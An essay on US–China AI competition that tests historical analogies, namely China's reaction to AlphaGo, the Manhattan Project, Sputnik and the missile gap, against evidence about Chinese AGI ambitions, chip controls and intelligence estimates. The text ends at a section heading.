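In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's London laboratory DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game invented in China more than two thousand years ago. In May 2017 it beat China's Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, in the Chinese town of Wuzhen. The State Council finished its AI plan on 8 July that year. Kai-Fu Lee, a former head of Google China, popularised the link between the matches and the plan in his 2018 book *AI Superpowers*, which called AlphaGo's victories China's "Sputnik moment". He wrote that more than 280 million people in China had watched the match against Lee Sedol.

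Some testimony supports him. In July 2017 two professors who had advised the Chinese government on AI told the *New York Times* that Lee Sedol's defeat had made a deep impression on the country's politicians. Chinese military officers also noticed, because Go rewards the kind of judgement that armies expect of commanders.

Beijing was already promoting AI before AlphaGo's match in Seoul, so the dates don't support the idea that AlphaGo set Chinese policy in motion. Chinese ministries issued the *“Internet+” Artificial Intelligence Three-Year Action and Implementation Plan* in May 2016, two months after the match, but its opening lines, in CSET's translation, state that its purpose was to carry out guidance the State Council had issued in 2015. The match against Ke Jie is an even less likely cause of the 2017 plan, because it ended only six weeks before the State Council finished that long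 document, which set targets for 2030. The authorities also didn't treat the Ke Jie match as a chance to rouse the nation. According to a leaked order, they told Chinese media not to broadcast it live.

China's 2017 national AI strategy does not mention Go. This is only weak evidence that Go didn't influence it, since a cabinet would be unlikely to justify a national strategy by citing a foreign company's Go program. As a reason to act, the strategy cites the world's major developed countries, which it says were treating AI as a major strategy and "intensifying the introduction of plans" for it. The Obama White House had published two reports on AI in October 2016, including a research strategy, and these probably mattered to the Chinese officials who wrote research strategies themselves.

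Lee Sedol's defeat may have raised AI from one item in an internet policy to a national priority in 2017. This more modest claim fits the dates and the professors' account. Proving it would require drafts or minutes from before and after March 2016, which are still not public. The phrase "Sputnik moment" came from people explaining China to English-speaking readers, so its popularity isn't evidence that Chinese leaders saw the matches that way.

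### How a Chinese analyst reads the Manhattan Project comparison

Li Yan directs the institute for technology and cyber security at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a Beijing think tank under the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. Two weeks after President Trump signed the Genesis Mission order, Li (2025) drew on a Chinese proverb in *America's Genesis Mission* to argue that copying the Manhattan Project would be like growing a southern fruit in the north.

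Li's main objection is that AI is a different kind of problem from the wartime project. That project succeeded because its leaders could concentrate resources on specific physical and engineering challenges until they achieved a "single-point breakthrough". AI improves through repeated changes to data, algorithms and computing power, its value comes from use in many parts of society, and nobody knows which technical path will work best. Li infers that building a central national platform would mean underestimating how decentralised innovation is, and cites China's progress with algorithms under chip restrictions as evidence that computing power isn't everything.

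The other objections are practical. The Trump administration has limited time in office and has cut federal research funding, yet the project it announced needs years of steady funding. Training models and running automated laboratories take a lot of electricity, which an ageing grid may struggle to supply. Government agencies, universities and rival companies would also have to share data and intellectual property. Li concludes that the Manhattan Project label is "little more than a political rallying point" and may hide these difficulties.

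This is a good use of Neustadt and May's method, because Li looks for differences that affect the remedy. But the criticism applies more to the label than to the programme. The Genesis order directs officials to identify many scientific challenges and to work with private companies, so it was never a plan for a single breakthrough. Li also claims that technology, talent and capital now "move freely", which is hard to reconcile with the chip restrictions in the same article. Li's case against central direction would apply equally to China's new whole-nation system, which Li does not mention.

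Li says Trump's order acknowledged that American science lags behind China's, although Li had already noted that the order names no country. The article appeared in English on a site about US–China relations, and it is better evidence of what a well-placed Chinese analyst wants Americans to think than of what Li's institute tells the leadership.

Li also uses a historical analogy, calling AI competition "not a sprint" but a "protracted war". Chinese readers would recognise the phrase from Mao Zedong's 1938 lectures *On Protracted War*, in which he argued that a weaker China could outlast Japan. The comparison favours China much as the Moon race favours the United States, because in each case the speaker's own side won. It also reverses the closing-window argument, because the weaker side in a protracted war gains by avoiding an early decisive battle.

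### Is China racing towards AGI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor who studies the risks and governance of frontier AI, thinks the race is mostly one-sided. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence — but U.S. companies are*, he writes that China's strategy puts long-term development first, while Silicon Valley is pursuing superintelligence. In a longer paper, *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), he treats the race to a decisive strategic advantage as a fiction that could come true if people act on it.

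*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) quotes a passage in which he grants that AI might at some point allow a leader to hold its position indefinitely. He disputes the claim that Beijing is already competing for that advantage.

Much of the story has American origins. According to Transformer, the ideas that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly and that the first to build it would dominate became popular in Washington after the release of ChatGPT, and American policymakers then settled on using chips to slow China down. Graylin, in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, accepts that the competition is real but questions the premise of a decisive race to AGI. Amadori and colleagues rely heavily on people such as Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, to set out the case for a decisive strategic advantage.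 This shows who has made the argument in English, but Chinese officials could hold the same belief without publishing it.

China's published policies mostly fit Ó hÉigeartaigh's account. In its AI+ Initiative, the State Council measures success by adoption, does not make AGI a goal and names no rival. Ministries and provinces have to carry out the initiative, so it is more than publicity. But a government would not announce a secret AGI programme in an instruction to every province, so the absence of AGI from the document can't rule one out.

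Chinese policy also refers to general AI. In April 2023 the Politburo told officials to attach importance to *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能), which can mean either AGI or "general-purpose AI", such as a chatbot that handles many tasks. Readers who expect a race will choose the first translation. The plan for 2026–2030 includes building "a brain-inspired general intelligence system", but lists it under brain science, alongside research on brain diseases. Its entry on AI covers chips, software, model design, key algorithms and data security. The AI+ Initiative also supports new model architectures and "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters, which a country would need for frontier models whether or not it was aiming at AGI.

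Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, suggests that China may be "racing on an entirely different course". In *China, the United States, and the AI Race*, he reports that Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, compared with about 34,000 in American factories. He adds that China may have taken this course "by choice or by necessity". If Beijing prefers applications, it would probably stay on this course even with plenty of chips, but if it is making do with a shortage, more chips could turn its attention to the frontier. Its behaviour under export controls can't show which is true.

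The case that China is racing is strongest on the military side. Chinese strategists describe a sequence in which armies first mechanise, then connect their forces through information networks, and then use AI throughout planning and combat, a stage they call "intelligentization" (智能化). In the summer of 2017, the State Council asked for AI to support command decisions, war games and defence equipment. At the party congress later that year, Xi called for faster military intelligentization. Janes reports that the new five-year plan prioritises the shift towards "intelligentised" warfare.

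Some officers have gone further. Chen Hanghui, of the army's command college, wrote of a battlefield "singularity", a point at which people could no longer keep up with combat run by machines. This resembles American talk of a decisive moment, but Chen's singularity concerns the pace of fighting, and an army could reach it with narrow systems that fly drones and pick targets. Articles by officers show which ideas are respectable in military colleges, but not what the leadership has approved, and they may be bids for money or promotion. Even orders to build an AI-equipped army would be evidence of an arms competition, not of a race to AGI.

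State spending is harder to fake than words. In 2024 China set up a third national chip fund with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and in early 2025 it created an AI investment fund of about 60 billion yuan. Froman puts American companies' investment in models, chips and AI infrastructure in the hundreds of billions of dollars, but the two Chinese funds are only a fraction of China's total, which includes spending by companies, banks and local governments. The funds are large enough to show that the state is serious about AI and about making its own chips. They are much weaker evidence of its purpose, because the same chips can train a frontier model, run a factory or guide a missile.

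Chinese executives have been more open about AGI than Chinese officials have. Amadori and colleagues list Alibaba among the companies explicitly aiming at superintelligence, but the headline they cite is about AGI, which Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, had called the company's primary objective. In September 2025, Wu went further and called superintelligence the ultimate goal. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has also said that his company is working towards AGI. These statements are good evidence that some people in China want AGI. But Wu and Liang also have investors to attract and researchers to recruit, as American executives do, and a Chinese company's ambitions are not necessarily state policy.

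Ó hÉigeartaigh's title compares China with American companies, which accounts for part of the contrast. Companies in both countries say they want AGI, and the US government's AI Action Plan, like China's AI+ Initiative, is mostly about building an industry and spreading its products. The difference between the two governments is therefore smaller than the title implies. The American government still seems closer to an AGI race, because an official commission recommended a programme to win one and officials designed chip controls partly to prevent China from reaching AGI first.

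Since the Politburo's discussions are closed, changes in how China uses scarce resources would be the most useful new evidence of whether it has decided to race. If it had, it would have good reason to take chips from ordinary users and give them to one or two laboratories, merge competing teams and stop publishing its best models. The AI+ Initiative is evidence against such a decision, because it supports open-source models and access to computing power across the economy. Beijing could reverse those policies, but outsiders would have a fair chance of noticing.

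Even if China isn't racing, it may not agree to slow down. Just before Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026, Rapley (2026) wrote in *America and China are stuck in different AI races* that the United States was running sprints and China a marathon. He thought Beijing took many of AI's dangers more seriously than Washington did. But he expected Xi to answer any request for restraint by telling the Americans to slow down their own systems, because China's laboratories did not appear close to recursive self-improvement and Beijing saw no reason to hold them back.

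## Does the comparison with the atomic bomb hold?

In 2017 Sam Altman warned American officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", for which no good public evidence has appeared. The scientists who urged the United States in 1939 to build an atomic bomb had much better grounds for fearing a rival. They still overestimated how far Germany would get, and the United States kept building the bomb after learning of the mistake.

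### The fear of a German bomb

Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann split the uranium atom in Berlin in December 1938. On 2 August 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt that the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard had helped write. It warned that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany had stopped selling ore from the Czech mines it had seized. Germany also had a large chemical industry and Werner Heisenberg, one of the best physicists alive.

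For two years the Americans did little. Then, in 1941, a British report persuaded them that a bomb was feasible and might be ready in time to affect the war. In June 1942 Roosevelt approved the construction of full-scale plants, and in September General Leslie Groves took command of the project.

That same June, Germany decided against a crash programme, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'*. Armaments minister Albert Speer and the physicists expected a bomb to take three to four years, too long to affect the war, and Germany needed the materials and workers elsewhere. Research continued on a small scale. In the spring of 1945, Heisenberg's group was still trying to get a reactor to sustain a chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago had done in December 1942.

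The American project cost about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945, roughly a thousand times the usual estimates of what Germany spent. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak and, according to the Bulletin article, accounted for 0.4 percent of American GDP in 1944. More than 80 percent of the money went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Hanford in Washington State, where huge plants produced enriched uranium and plutonium. Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory most people associate with the Manhattan Project, received about 4 percent.

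By early 1944 British intelligence had largely concluded that Germany had no large programme, but Groves was unwilling to rely on that. In November an American mission following the Allied armies found papers in Strasbourg showing that the German work was still at an early stage, but some doubt remained. Rehman (2025) recounts in *The Battle for Brilliant Minds* that on 18 December 1944 Moe Berg, a former baseball player working for American intelligence, posed as a physics student to attend a lecture by Heisenberg in Zurich. Berg reportedly had orders to shoot Heisenberg if the lecture suggested that Germany was close to a bomb, which it did not.

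The Bulletin article accepts that American scientists were right to push for a bomb, given how little they knew in 1942. It argues that better intelligence could have delayed the arrival of nuclear weapons and left the Soviet Union with no American secrets to steal. This is plausible, but the intelligence would have had to be extremely good. A decision not to build something leaves few traces, Hitler could have reversed it, and the consequences of wrongly trusting it would have been appalling. The history is therefore a stronger argument for spending heavily on finding out what a rival is doing than for or against racing.

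### Why the work continued

By the time the Americans reached Strasbourg, the project had acquired other purposes. In May 1943 its supervising committee had discussed where to use the first bomb and favoured the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific. Groves testified in 1954 that he had regarded Russia as the enemy from about two weeks after he took charge. There was also political pressure to justify the cost. James Byrnes, who ran the American war economy, warned Roosevelt in March 1945 that if the project failed after costing nearly $2 billion, there would be relentless investigation and criticism.

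The physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos at the end of 1944 after learning that Germany had no bomb. Historians know of no other scientist there who left for that reason. Some stayed because they wanted to end the war with Japan, some because they wanted to see whether the device would work, and some because they thought governments would never agree to control such a weapon until they had seen it.

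In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) examines the atomic scientists' reasons, as recorded in Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, and finds them "eerily similar" to some that AI developers give today. Tallarita infers that somebody will almost certainly build superintelligence if it is technically feasible. A single wartime precedent can't support such a confident forecast, but it does show that work can continue after the original reason for a race disappears. Even if everyone in Washington came to believe that China was not racing towards AGI, American laboratories would still face pressure from investors, customers and one another.

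### Four years of monopoly

In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, told the secretary of war that any country with good scientific resources could catch up in three or four years. Groves thought the Soviet Union might need as many as twenty, in large part because of uranium. The United States and Britain were quietly buying up nearly all the high-grade ore being mined, and he believed the Soviet Union had little of its own. In July 1948 the CIA still considered mid-1953 the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

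The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. It had found ore in East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Central Asia. It also had the American plutonium design from Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, and historians often estimate that spying saved it a year or two. The US government had published an account of the Manhattan Project's methods in August 1945, within days of Hiroshima. The bombing had already revealed the most useful fact, that such a weapon worked. This history strongly supports Gwern's worry that the first success in building AGI would show everyone else it could be done.

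The benefits of the monopoly are harder to establish. The bombs helped end the war with Japan, although historians disagree about how much they contributed compared with the Soviet attack on Japanese-held Manchuria. Afterwards the United States could cut its armed forces from about 12 million people to 1.6 million in two years while still offering Western Europe some protection. The monopoly may also have deterred a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but there is little sign that Stalin was planning one.

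The American atomic monopoly did not get Soviet troops out of Eastern Europe. It didn't prevent the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948 or the blockade of West Berlin that June. During the blockade President Harry Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but they could not carry atomic bombs, and cargo planes kept the city supplied. The monopoly also failed to win Soviet consent to the Baruch Plan of 1946, the American proposal for international control of atomic energy. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work Hatz reviewed, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance. They expect rivals to react the same way to any AI agreement that locks in one country's lead.

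These results were modest partly because the United States had few bombs, with nine in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. It was also reluctant to use them. Some Americans called for preventive war, but Truman would not start one. A seemingly overwhelming lead can be of limited use to a government unwilling to kill hundreds of thousands of people for a political concession.

People who expect AI to bring a decisive strategic advantage can reasonably reply that an atomic bomb did not help its owner design the next one. If recursive self-improvement works, then, the 1940s are a poor guide. If it doesn't, the precedent suggests that a lead of a few months is unlikely to be enough to dominate a rival, since four years of nuclear monopoly gave the United States little control over Soviet behaviour.

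### What the comparison gets right

Both technologies worried some of the people who knew them best. In 2023 leading AI researchers signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, and Elon Musk called AI a "significantly higher risk" than nuclear weapons (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2024). In a *Financial Times* column that Al Bayan (2026) published in Arabic, the economic historian Adam Tooze objects that the first atomic bombs could destroy cities but not civilisations, and he dates the existential danger to the hydrogen bomb of the 1950s.

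That is true of the weapons themselves, but the builders of the first bomb did consider a way it might kill everyone. In the summer of 1942 Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. Well before the first test, other physicists in the group calculated that it would not. AI developers who worry about losing control of their systems have no equivalent calculation. On this point the comparison makes AI look more manageable than it is.

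A second similarity is that progress depends on a few physical inputs. Most of the Manhattan Project's money went on making fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction. AI developers spend heavily on chips and the data centres that hold them. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI* points to this shared need for infrastructure, and adds that AI now rests on known mathematics and model designs, and that innovation comes largely from refining them. If the basic ideas are widely known, control over chips matters more.

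Hatz describes several proposals to treat advanced chips much as governments treat fissile material. One of them, O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace", is named after President Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace programme. Member countries would regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits widely, and restrict essential inputs to countries that did not join. The chip supply chain is a promising place for such controls because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of those chips.

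But chips and plutonium constrain their users differently. Every bomb needs its own plutonium, while a company that has trained a model can copy it at almost no cost, and a rival can imitate some of its abilities through distillation. Better methods also keep reducing the compute needed for a given level of ability. Chip controls may still be valuable because they can slow a rival and limit how many copies of a model it runs, but they can't keep an ability out of its reach permanently, just as the attempt to corner uranium didn't permanently keep the bomb from other countries.

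The comparison is also reasonable as a warning of strategic upheaval. A paper from OpenAI suggests that the closest analogue to AI may be the first years of the Cold War, when a range of powerful new technologies forced governments to rethink security. This version requires less historical similarity because it compares two periods and doesn't depend on a single decisive device.

### Where it breaks down

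| Feature | Atomic bomb, 1942–1949 | Frontier AI, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Product | A weapon | A general-purpose technology |
| Developer | The state, using private contractors | Competing private companies |
| Access | The government keeps every bomb | Companies sell access, and some publish their models |
| Scarce input | Fissile material, which each bomb uses up | Advanced chips, which developers can reuse |
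| Sign of success | A nuclear explosion | No agreed test for AGI |
| Result of being first | Four years of monopoly and limited political gains | Unknown, and dependent on whether AI can improve itself |

Scholars agree most about the first row. Hatz finds that they tend not to class AI competition as a whole as an arms race, because AI is a general-purpose technology, though they accept that it could include an arms race in military uses. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* draws a stronger conclusion from the same fact, calling it "conceptually flawed" to base AI policy on the nuclear analogy. That goes too far if it rules out borrowing particular tools, such as inspections, but AI's range of uses is a serious problem for any bargain modelled on nuclear treaties. A country can give up nuclear weapons and keep its nuclear power stations, but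 it would find it much harder to give up the most capable AI and keep the economic benefits, because the same model may write software, design drugs and plan cyberattacks.

A successful bomb test is also much easier to recognise than the arrival of AGI. An American aircraft picked up debris from the Soviet test within days, and Truman announced it on 23 September 1949. No such signal would mark the arrival of AGI. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticises the Trump administration for treating AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". Without an agreed test, a government may not know whether its rival has reached AGI, and may chase an advance that never happened. The engineer Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin article on arms races, warns that a country can fairly easily fake advances in AI, and that others may then spend a great deal trying to match them.

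#### Secrecy and release

The Manhattan Project is famous for its secrecy, but it failed to keep its main secrets from Moscow. Toby Ord, another of the scholars in Hatz's review, concludes that even with Los Alamos-level security, the key ideas behind powerful AI would leak and rival teams would stay close behind. This is an argument against leaving safety research until just before the decisive advance, because the leader would have little time for it. Zaidi and Dafoe add that secrecy can damage an organisation's own deliberations and the trust that cooperation requires. Both points count against a closed national AGI programme, but not against protecting a finished model from theft. A thief who copies a model has the finished product, whereas the Soviet Union still needed years of industrial work after stealing a bomb design.

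AI companies make much of their work available to the public. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) quotes a *Foreign Affairs* essay that finds "no comparable analog" in the nuclear world to releasing a transformative, widely usable capability to the public. This may be the most important difference for policy, because nuclear governance mostly aims to stop more states from acquiring weapons, while AI governance has to deal with millions of users, some of them malicious, and with publicly downloadable models that no one can recall.

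Gibbons argues that analysts have paid too little attention to three parts of the analogy: command and control, safety, and the Manhattan Project framing itself. She finds the comparison useful for command and control. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the heads of frontier AI companies can decide whether to release models that may eventually harm millions of people. Members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to strike first, polls show that most Americans are uncomfortable with sole authority, and some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to agree to a launch. She sees a similar concern about the concentration of power in AI.

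The comparison holds only in part, as Gibbons herself notes, because harm from AI comes after a company releases a model, when other people misuse it. This gives governments more chances to intervene than they would have after a launch order. A company can withdraw a model it runs on its own servers, but not one it has published. Gibbons wants to give the US government time to deal with these threats, which is almost the opposite of what people usually mean when they call for a Manhattan Project. *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) reaches a related conclusion, that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks.

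#### Private money

Tooze's main objection is about who builds the technology and who pays for it. The Manhattan Project was state industrial policy, and it helped begin an era in which the American government funded research at large universities. AI grew out of search engines and advertising. The technology companies at first paid for it from their own cash, then turned to Wall Street as costs rose. *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026) contrasts "ascetic bombmakers wrestling with their souls" with a technology that runs on "trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering".

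The contrast is a little too neat, because private interests were part of the nuclear arms race too, though they became powerful mainly after the war. Tooze also cites a Brookings estimate that the United States spent about $5.5 trillion on nuclear weapons between 1940 and 1996, and observes that private contractors worked hard to keep Washington alarmed enough to go on paying. The more telling difference is the financial effect of stopping. Tooze reports a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have caused a stock market crash. A pause in AI might, so many more people would lose money. But investors can also lose patience with AI, a risk Groves never faced. The historian Niall Ferguson, writing at the Hoover Institution, sees two barely controlled races, one among companies and one between superpowers, and finds that "the only constraints are financial and physical"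 (Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*).

Tooze also complains that historical analogies console people. When people are uncertain, they turn to history for a story whose ending they already know and can live with. They talk about the Manhattan Project and say less about Hiroshima and Nagasaki. This complaint fits the Genesis order better than the researchers who compare AI with nuclear weapons because they fear extinction, and who find no comfort in the comparison.

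### Apollo as the better model

After President Trump signed the Genesis order, CAFE's *Is America Really at War Over AI?* found it telling that he had compared a scientific programme to building a bomb rather than to Apollo or the Human Genome Project. Matt Chessen, a former American diplomat, and Craig Martell, the Defense Department's first chief digital and AI officer, had already made a detailed case for Apollo in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), a response to the USCC's recommendation. They accept that the United States should lead in AGI and that a very large national programme could help. They calculate that the Manhattan Project and Apollo each took about 0.4 percent of GDP a year, or $100 billion today, so their argument is about how to organise the money rather than how much to spend.

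Their first objection to the wartime model is that people adopt technology they trust, and a secret military programme would destroy that trust. They point to nuclear power, which by their count has caused only 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years but still suffers from its association with weapons. They also think a contest of scale would suit China, which builds power stations and other infrastructure faster than America. Finally, they reject the idea that AGI is a "wonder weapon" that brings a decisive advantage simply by existing.

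Their alternative is an open, civilian programme that would help small businesses adopt AI, much as agricultural extension offices once brought new methods to farmers. It would also pay for research that companies neglect, including safety and alternatives to today's dominant model designs, and build shared datasets and more power plants. American diplomats would present the programme as peaceful science, to reduce the risk of a militarised race with China.

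Most of these proposals would suit a general-purpose technology, and the ones on adoption and neglected research are especially sensible. But Apollo had a single goal, while Chessen and Martell want dozens of results across the whole economy. Farm extension, which they mention only in passing, is a closer precedent. Apollo was also a contest with the Soviet Union, so Beijing might not find an "Apollo programme for AGI" much more reassuring than a Manhattan Project. Beijing would care more about whether the programme was in fact open and whether the American armed forces had priority in using the results.

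### Has China learned the project's lessons?

Jack Burnham and Annie Fixler of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, still treat the Manhattan Project as a model but draw a different lesson from it. In *China Is Winning the AI Race With America's Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (Burnham and Fixler, 2025), they argue that a three-year dash could not have produced the bomb without decades of scientific culture behind it. America had attracted talented people whom fascism drove out of Europe, and it shared ideas openly with Britain. They believe China is now applying these lessons, through talent and steady research funding, while the United States risks forgetting them.

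The argument that the Manhattan Project depended on foreign talent is right. Fermi, Szilard, Teller and Hans Bethe had all left Europe before the war, and two refugees in Britain, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, wrote the 1940 memorandum that first showed how little pure uranium-235 a bomb might need. Germany had driven out many of the people who could have helped it build a bomb. A government that copied the project's budget and secrecy but turned away foreign scientists would leave out one of the main causes of the project's success.

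The argument about funding is weaker. Burnham and Fixler say government must support science as an "endless frontier", a phrase from a report Vannevar Bush published in July 1945. Bush was asking for support that the government did not yet provide. Before the war, universities, foundations and companies paid for most American physics, and large, steady federal funding came mainly after the bomb and partly because of it. The Manhattan Project is therefore not evidence that decades of government funding for basic science produce a breakthrough, although there are other good reasons to think such funding helps.

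It is also unclear whether China has learned the lesson about talent. China trains many engineers and has built strong laboratories, but the wartime United States drew much of its advantage from foreigners who wanted to live there. The Bulletin article on arms races reported in 2022 that more than 85 percent of Chinese doctoral students in the United States intended to stay and did so. That figure may have fallen since, as America has become less welcoming and China's own AI companies have grown. If so, American immigration policy would be partly to blame, and a crash programme to build AGI would do little to reverse the fall.

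## Does the comparison with Sputnik, the missile gap and the Moon landing hold?

Americans who compare AI with the space race usually have in mind that the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, and that the United States then won the race to the Moon. The "missile gap", which came between the two and gets less attention today, was a supposed Soviet lead in missiles that did not exist. The United States itself chose a Moon landing as the goal of the race, partly because Americans thought they could get there first.

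### What Sputnik proved

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957. Ryan and Keeley write in *Sputnik and US Intelligence* that the satellite, an aluminium sphere slightly larger than a basketball, caused a psychological shock that changed American priorities in the 1960s. A second satellite, which weighed about half a ton and carried a dog, followed on 3 November.

The rocket was more worrying than the satellite, because a rocket that can lift half a ton into orbit can also carry a nuclear warhead to another continent. Moscow had announced in August that it had tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM). The CIA's *The Soviet ICBM Program* (1957), which the American intelligence agencies completed that December, concluded that Soviet engines were powerful enough for such a missile but was more cautious about guidance. A small error that still leaves a satellite in a usable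 orbit may make a missile useless. One senior officer on the Joint Staff doubted that flight tests specifically of an ICBM had begun. The two satellites also could not show how many missiles Soviet factories were making.

President Eisenhower knew more about Soviet capabilities than the public did. American U-2 spy planes had been secretly photographing the Soviet Union since July 1956 and had found no sign of the large bomber fleet that the US Air Force feared. His intelligence agencies had also warned that the Soviets could launch a satellite in 1957. Four days after Sputnik's launch, Deputy Defense Secretary Donald Quarles told him that an American army rocket could have put up a satellite more than a year earlier, but the administration had preferred a rocket with fewer military associations. Quarles added that Moscow might have done the United States a favour, because flying a satellite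 over other countries without permission set a useful precedent for American spy satellites. The next day Eisenhower told reporters that Sputnik did not raise his apprehensions "one iota", but he could not cite his best evidence, the U-2 photographs, without revealing the secret flights.

Few people found this reassuring, and the alarm led to several lasting institutions. In February 1958 the Defense Department set up the Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA), which later paid for the computer network that grew into the internet. NASA opened in October. The National Defense Education Act, signed in September, provided about $1 billion over four years for student loans, graduate fellowships and the teaching of science, mathematics and languages. Congress more than tripled the National Science Foundation's budget in a single year.

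The best argument for a Sputnik moment is that a country can overreact to an event and still spend the money well. But the alarm over Sputnik funded plans that already existed. Officials and senators had been working on education bills before the launch, and NASA took over an existing aeronautics agency with about 8,000 employees. An alarm about AI would probably do the same, so its value depends on which plans already exist, and a poor plan can benefit as easily as a good one.

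### The missile gap

The Soviet launches also led American analysts to expect the first Soviet ICBMs sooner. They had forecast that the missiles would be ready in 1960 or 1961. They changed this to between mid-1958 and mid-1959, according to the CIA's *Soviet ICBM and Other Ballistic Missiles*. The first ICBM formally entered service in January 1960, so the older forecast was closer.

The forecasts of how many missiles Moscow would have were much further off.

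| Date of estimate | Main figure for Soviet ICBMs around mid-1961 |
|---|---|
| December 1957 | 500 at some point between mid-1960 and mid-1962 |
| August 1958 | 500 during 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960 | 140–200 on launchers |
| August 1960 | About 150 on launchers |
| June 1961 | 50–100 launchers |
| September 1961, with satellite photographs | 10–25 launchers |

The earliest missile-gap figures described what Soviet industry could do, but readers could easily take them for predictions. In a footnote to the August 1958 National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities in Guided Missiles and Space Vehicles*, analysts explained that they had chosen the figures of 100 and 500 missiles arbitrarily, to give some measure of Soviet capacity. They had no direct evidence that Moscow was preparing to produce or deploy ICBMs. But they also wrote in the main text that Soviet planners intended to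 have a sizeable force as early as practicable, so it was understandable if readers expected 500 missiles.

Later analysts tried to forecast what Moscow would actually build, and had to rely heavily on what they thought it wanted. In August 1960 they acknowledged in the National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack Through Mid-1965* that they still could not positively identify any operational launch site away from the test range. They calculated how many missiles an attack on American bomber bases would take, but the answer varied too much with their assumptions to be reliable. The army's intelligence chief objected that much of the direct evidence was negative, and that dismissing it as insufficient was bound to lead to "unrealistic over-estimation".

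The agencies disagreed widely about how many missiles the Soviet Union would have. The army and navy expected 50 on launchers in mid-1961, the CIA 150 and the air force 200, according to the CIA's *Briefing Notes re Soviet Capabilities for Long Range Attack* (1961). For mid-1963 their forecasts were 200, 400 and 700. The air force would operate the American ICBMs built in response, and the army and navy competed with it for money, so each service's forecast supported its case for funding. That doesn't prove that anyone was insincere. Even the lowest forecast for 1961 was at least twice the figure the agencies settled on that September.

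#### A window that Moscow did not use

These estimates also described a closing window, but it was Moscow's. The National Intelligence Estimate *Soviet Capabilities for Strategic Attack Through Mid-1964*, completed in February 1960, examined whether Soviet leaders might build missiles fast enough to impose their will on the United States in 1961. After that, the Americans would have many more missiles in protected sites, and an attack would need far more Soviet ones. Analysts calculated that 400 to 500 Soviet missiles on launchers could severely damage American bomber bases and unprotected missile sites in 1961, but that the Soviet Union would still have to expect retaliation. They concluded that Moscow would not see this as "decisive military superiority" and would not pay for a crash programme that was likely to provoke American countermeasures.

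The air force disagreed. Its intelligence chief believed Moscow was seeking decisive superiority, whatever the cost. This dispute closely resembles today's argument about whether Beijing wants a decisive strategic advantage in AI. In both cases, one side infers a rival's plans from what it stands to gain, while the other looks for signs that the rival is making the necessary effort. In 1960 the second method worked better, although its forecast was still far too high.

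#### What the photographs showed

U-2 flights over the Soviet Union ended in May 1960, when a Soviet missile shot one down. That August, the first successful Corona spy satellite returned its film. The CIA's *Penetrating the Iron Curtain* (Bird, 2013) credits the two systems with the intelligence breakthrough. By September 1961, US intelligence agencies believed they had good coverage of more than half the areas where Soviet ICBMs were most likely to be. The National Intelligence Estimate *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961) made a "sharp downward revision" to their estimate of Soviet ICBM strength, though the US Air Force still believed the Soviets had about 50 launchers.

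Sputnik helped Moscow bluff about its missile strength. In *Memorandum from Gen. Cabell to Gen. Taylor*, Cabell (1961), then acting head of the CIA, told the White House that Moscow had probably decided in about 1958 to deploy only a few of its first ICBMs, which were very cumbersome, and to wait for a smaller model. He added that Soviet propaganda had relied heavily on successes in space to cultivate an image of great missile strength.

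The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article on arms races quotes Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear adviser, who recalled that the 1961 estimate gave the Soviets "exactly four ICBMs" against about forty American ones. The declassified estimate gives 10 to 25 launchers. The United States was ahead on either figure, though perhaps not by ten to one. The photographs behind that estimate also supported the existing estimate of 250 to 300 launchers for medium-range missiles, most within reach of Western Europe. West Germans and Britons had good reason to fear Soviet missiles in 1961, even though Americans had overestimated the threat to their own country.

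#### What the gap built

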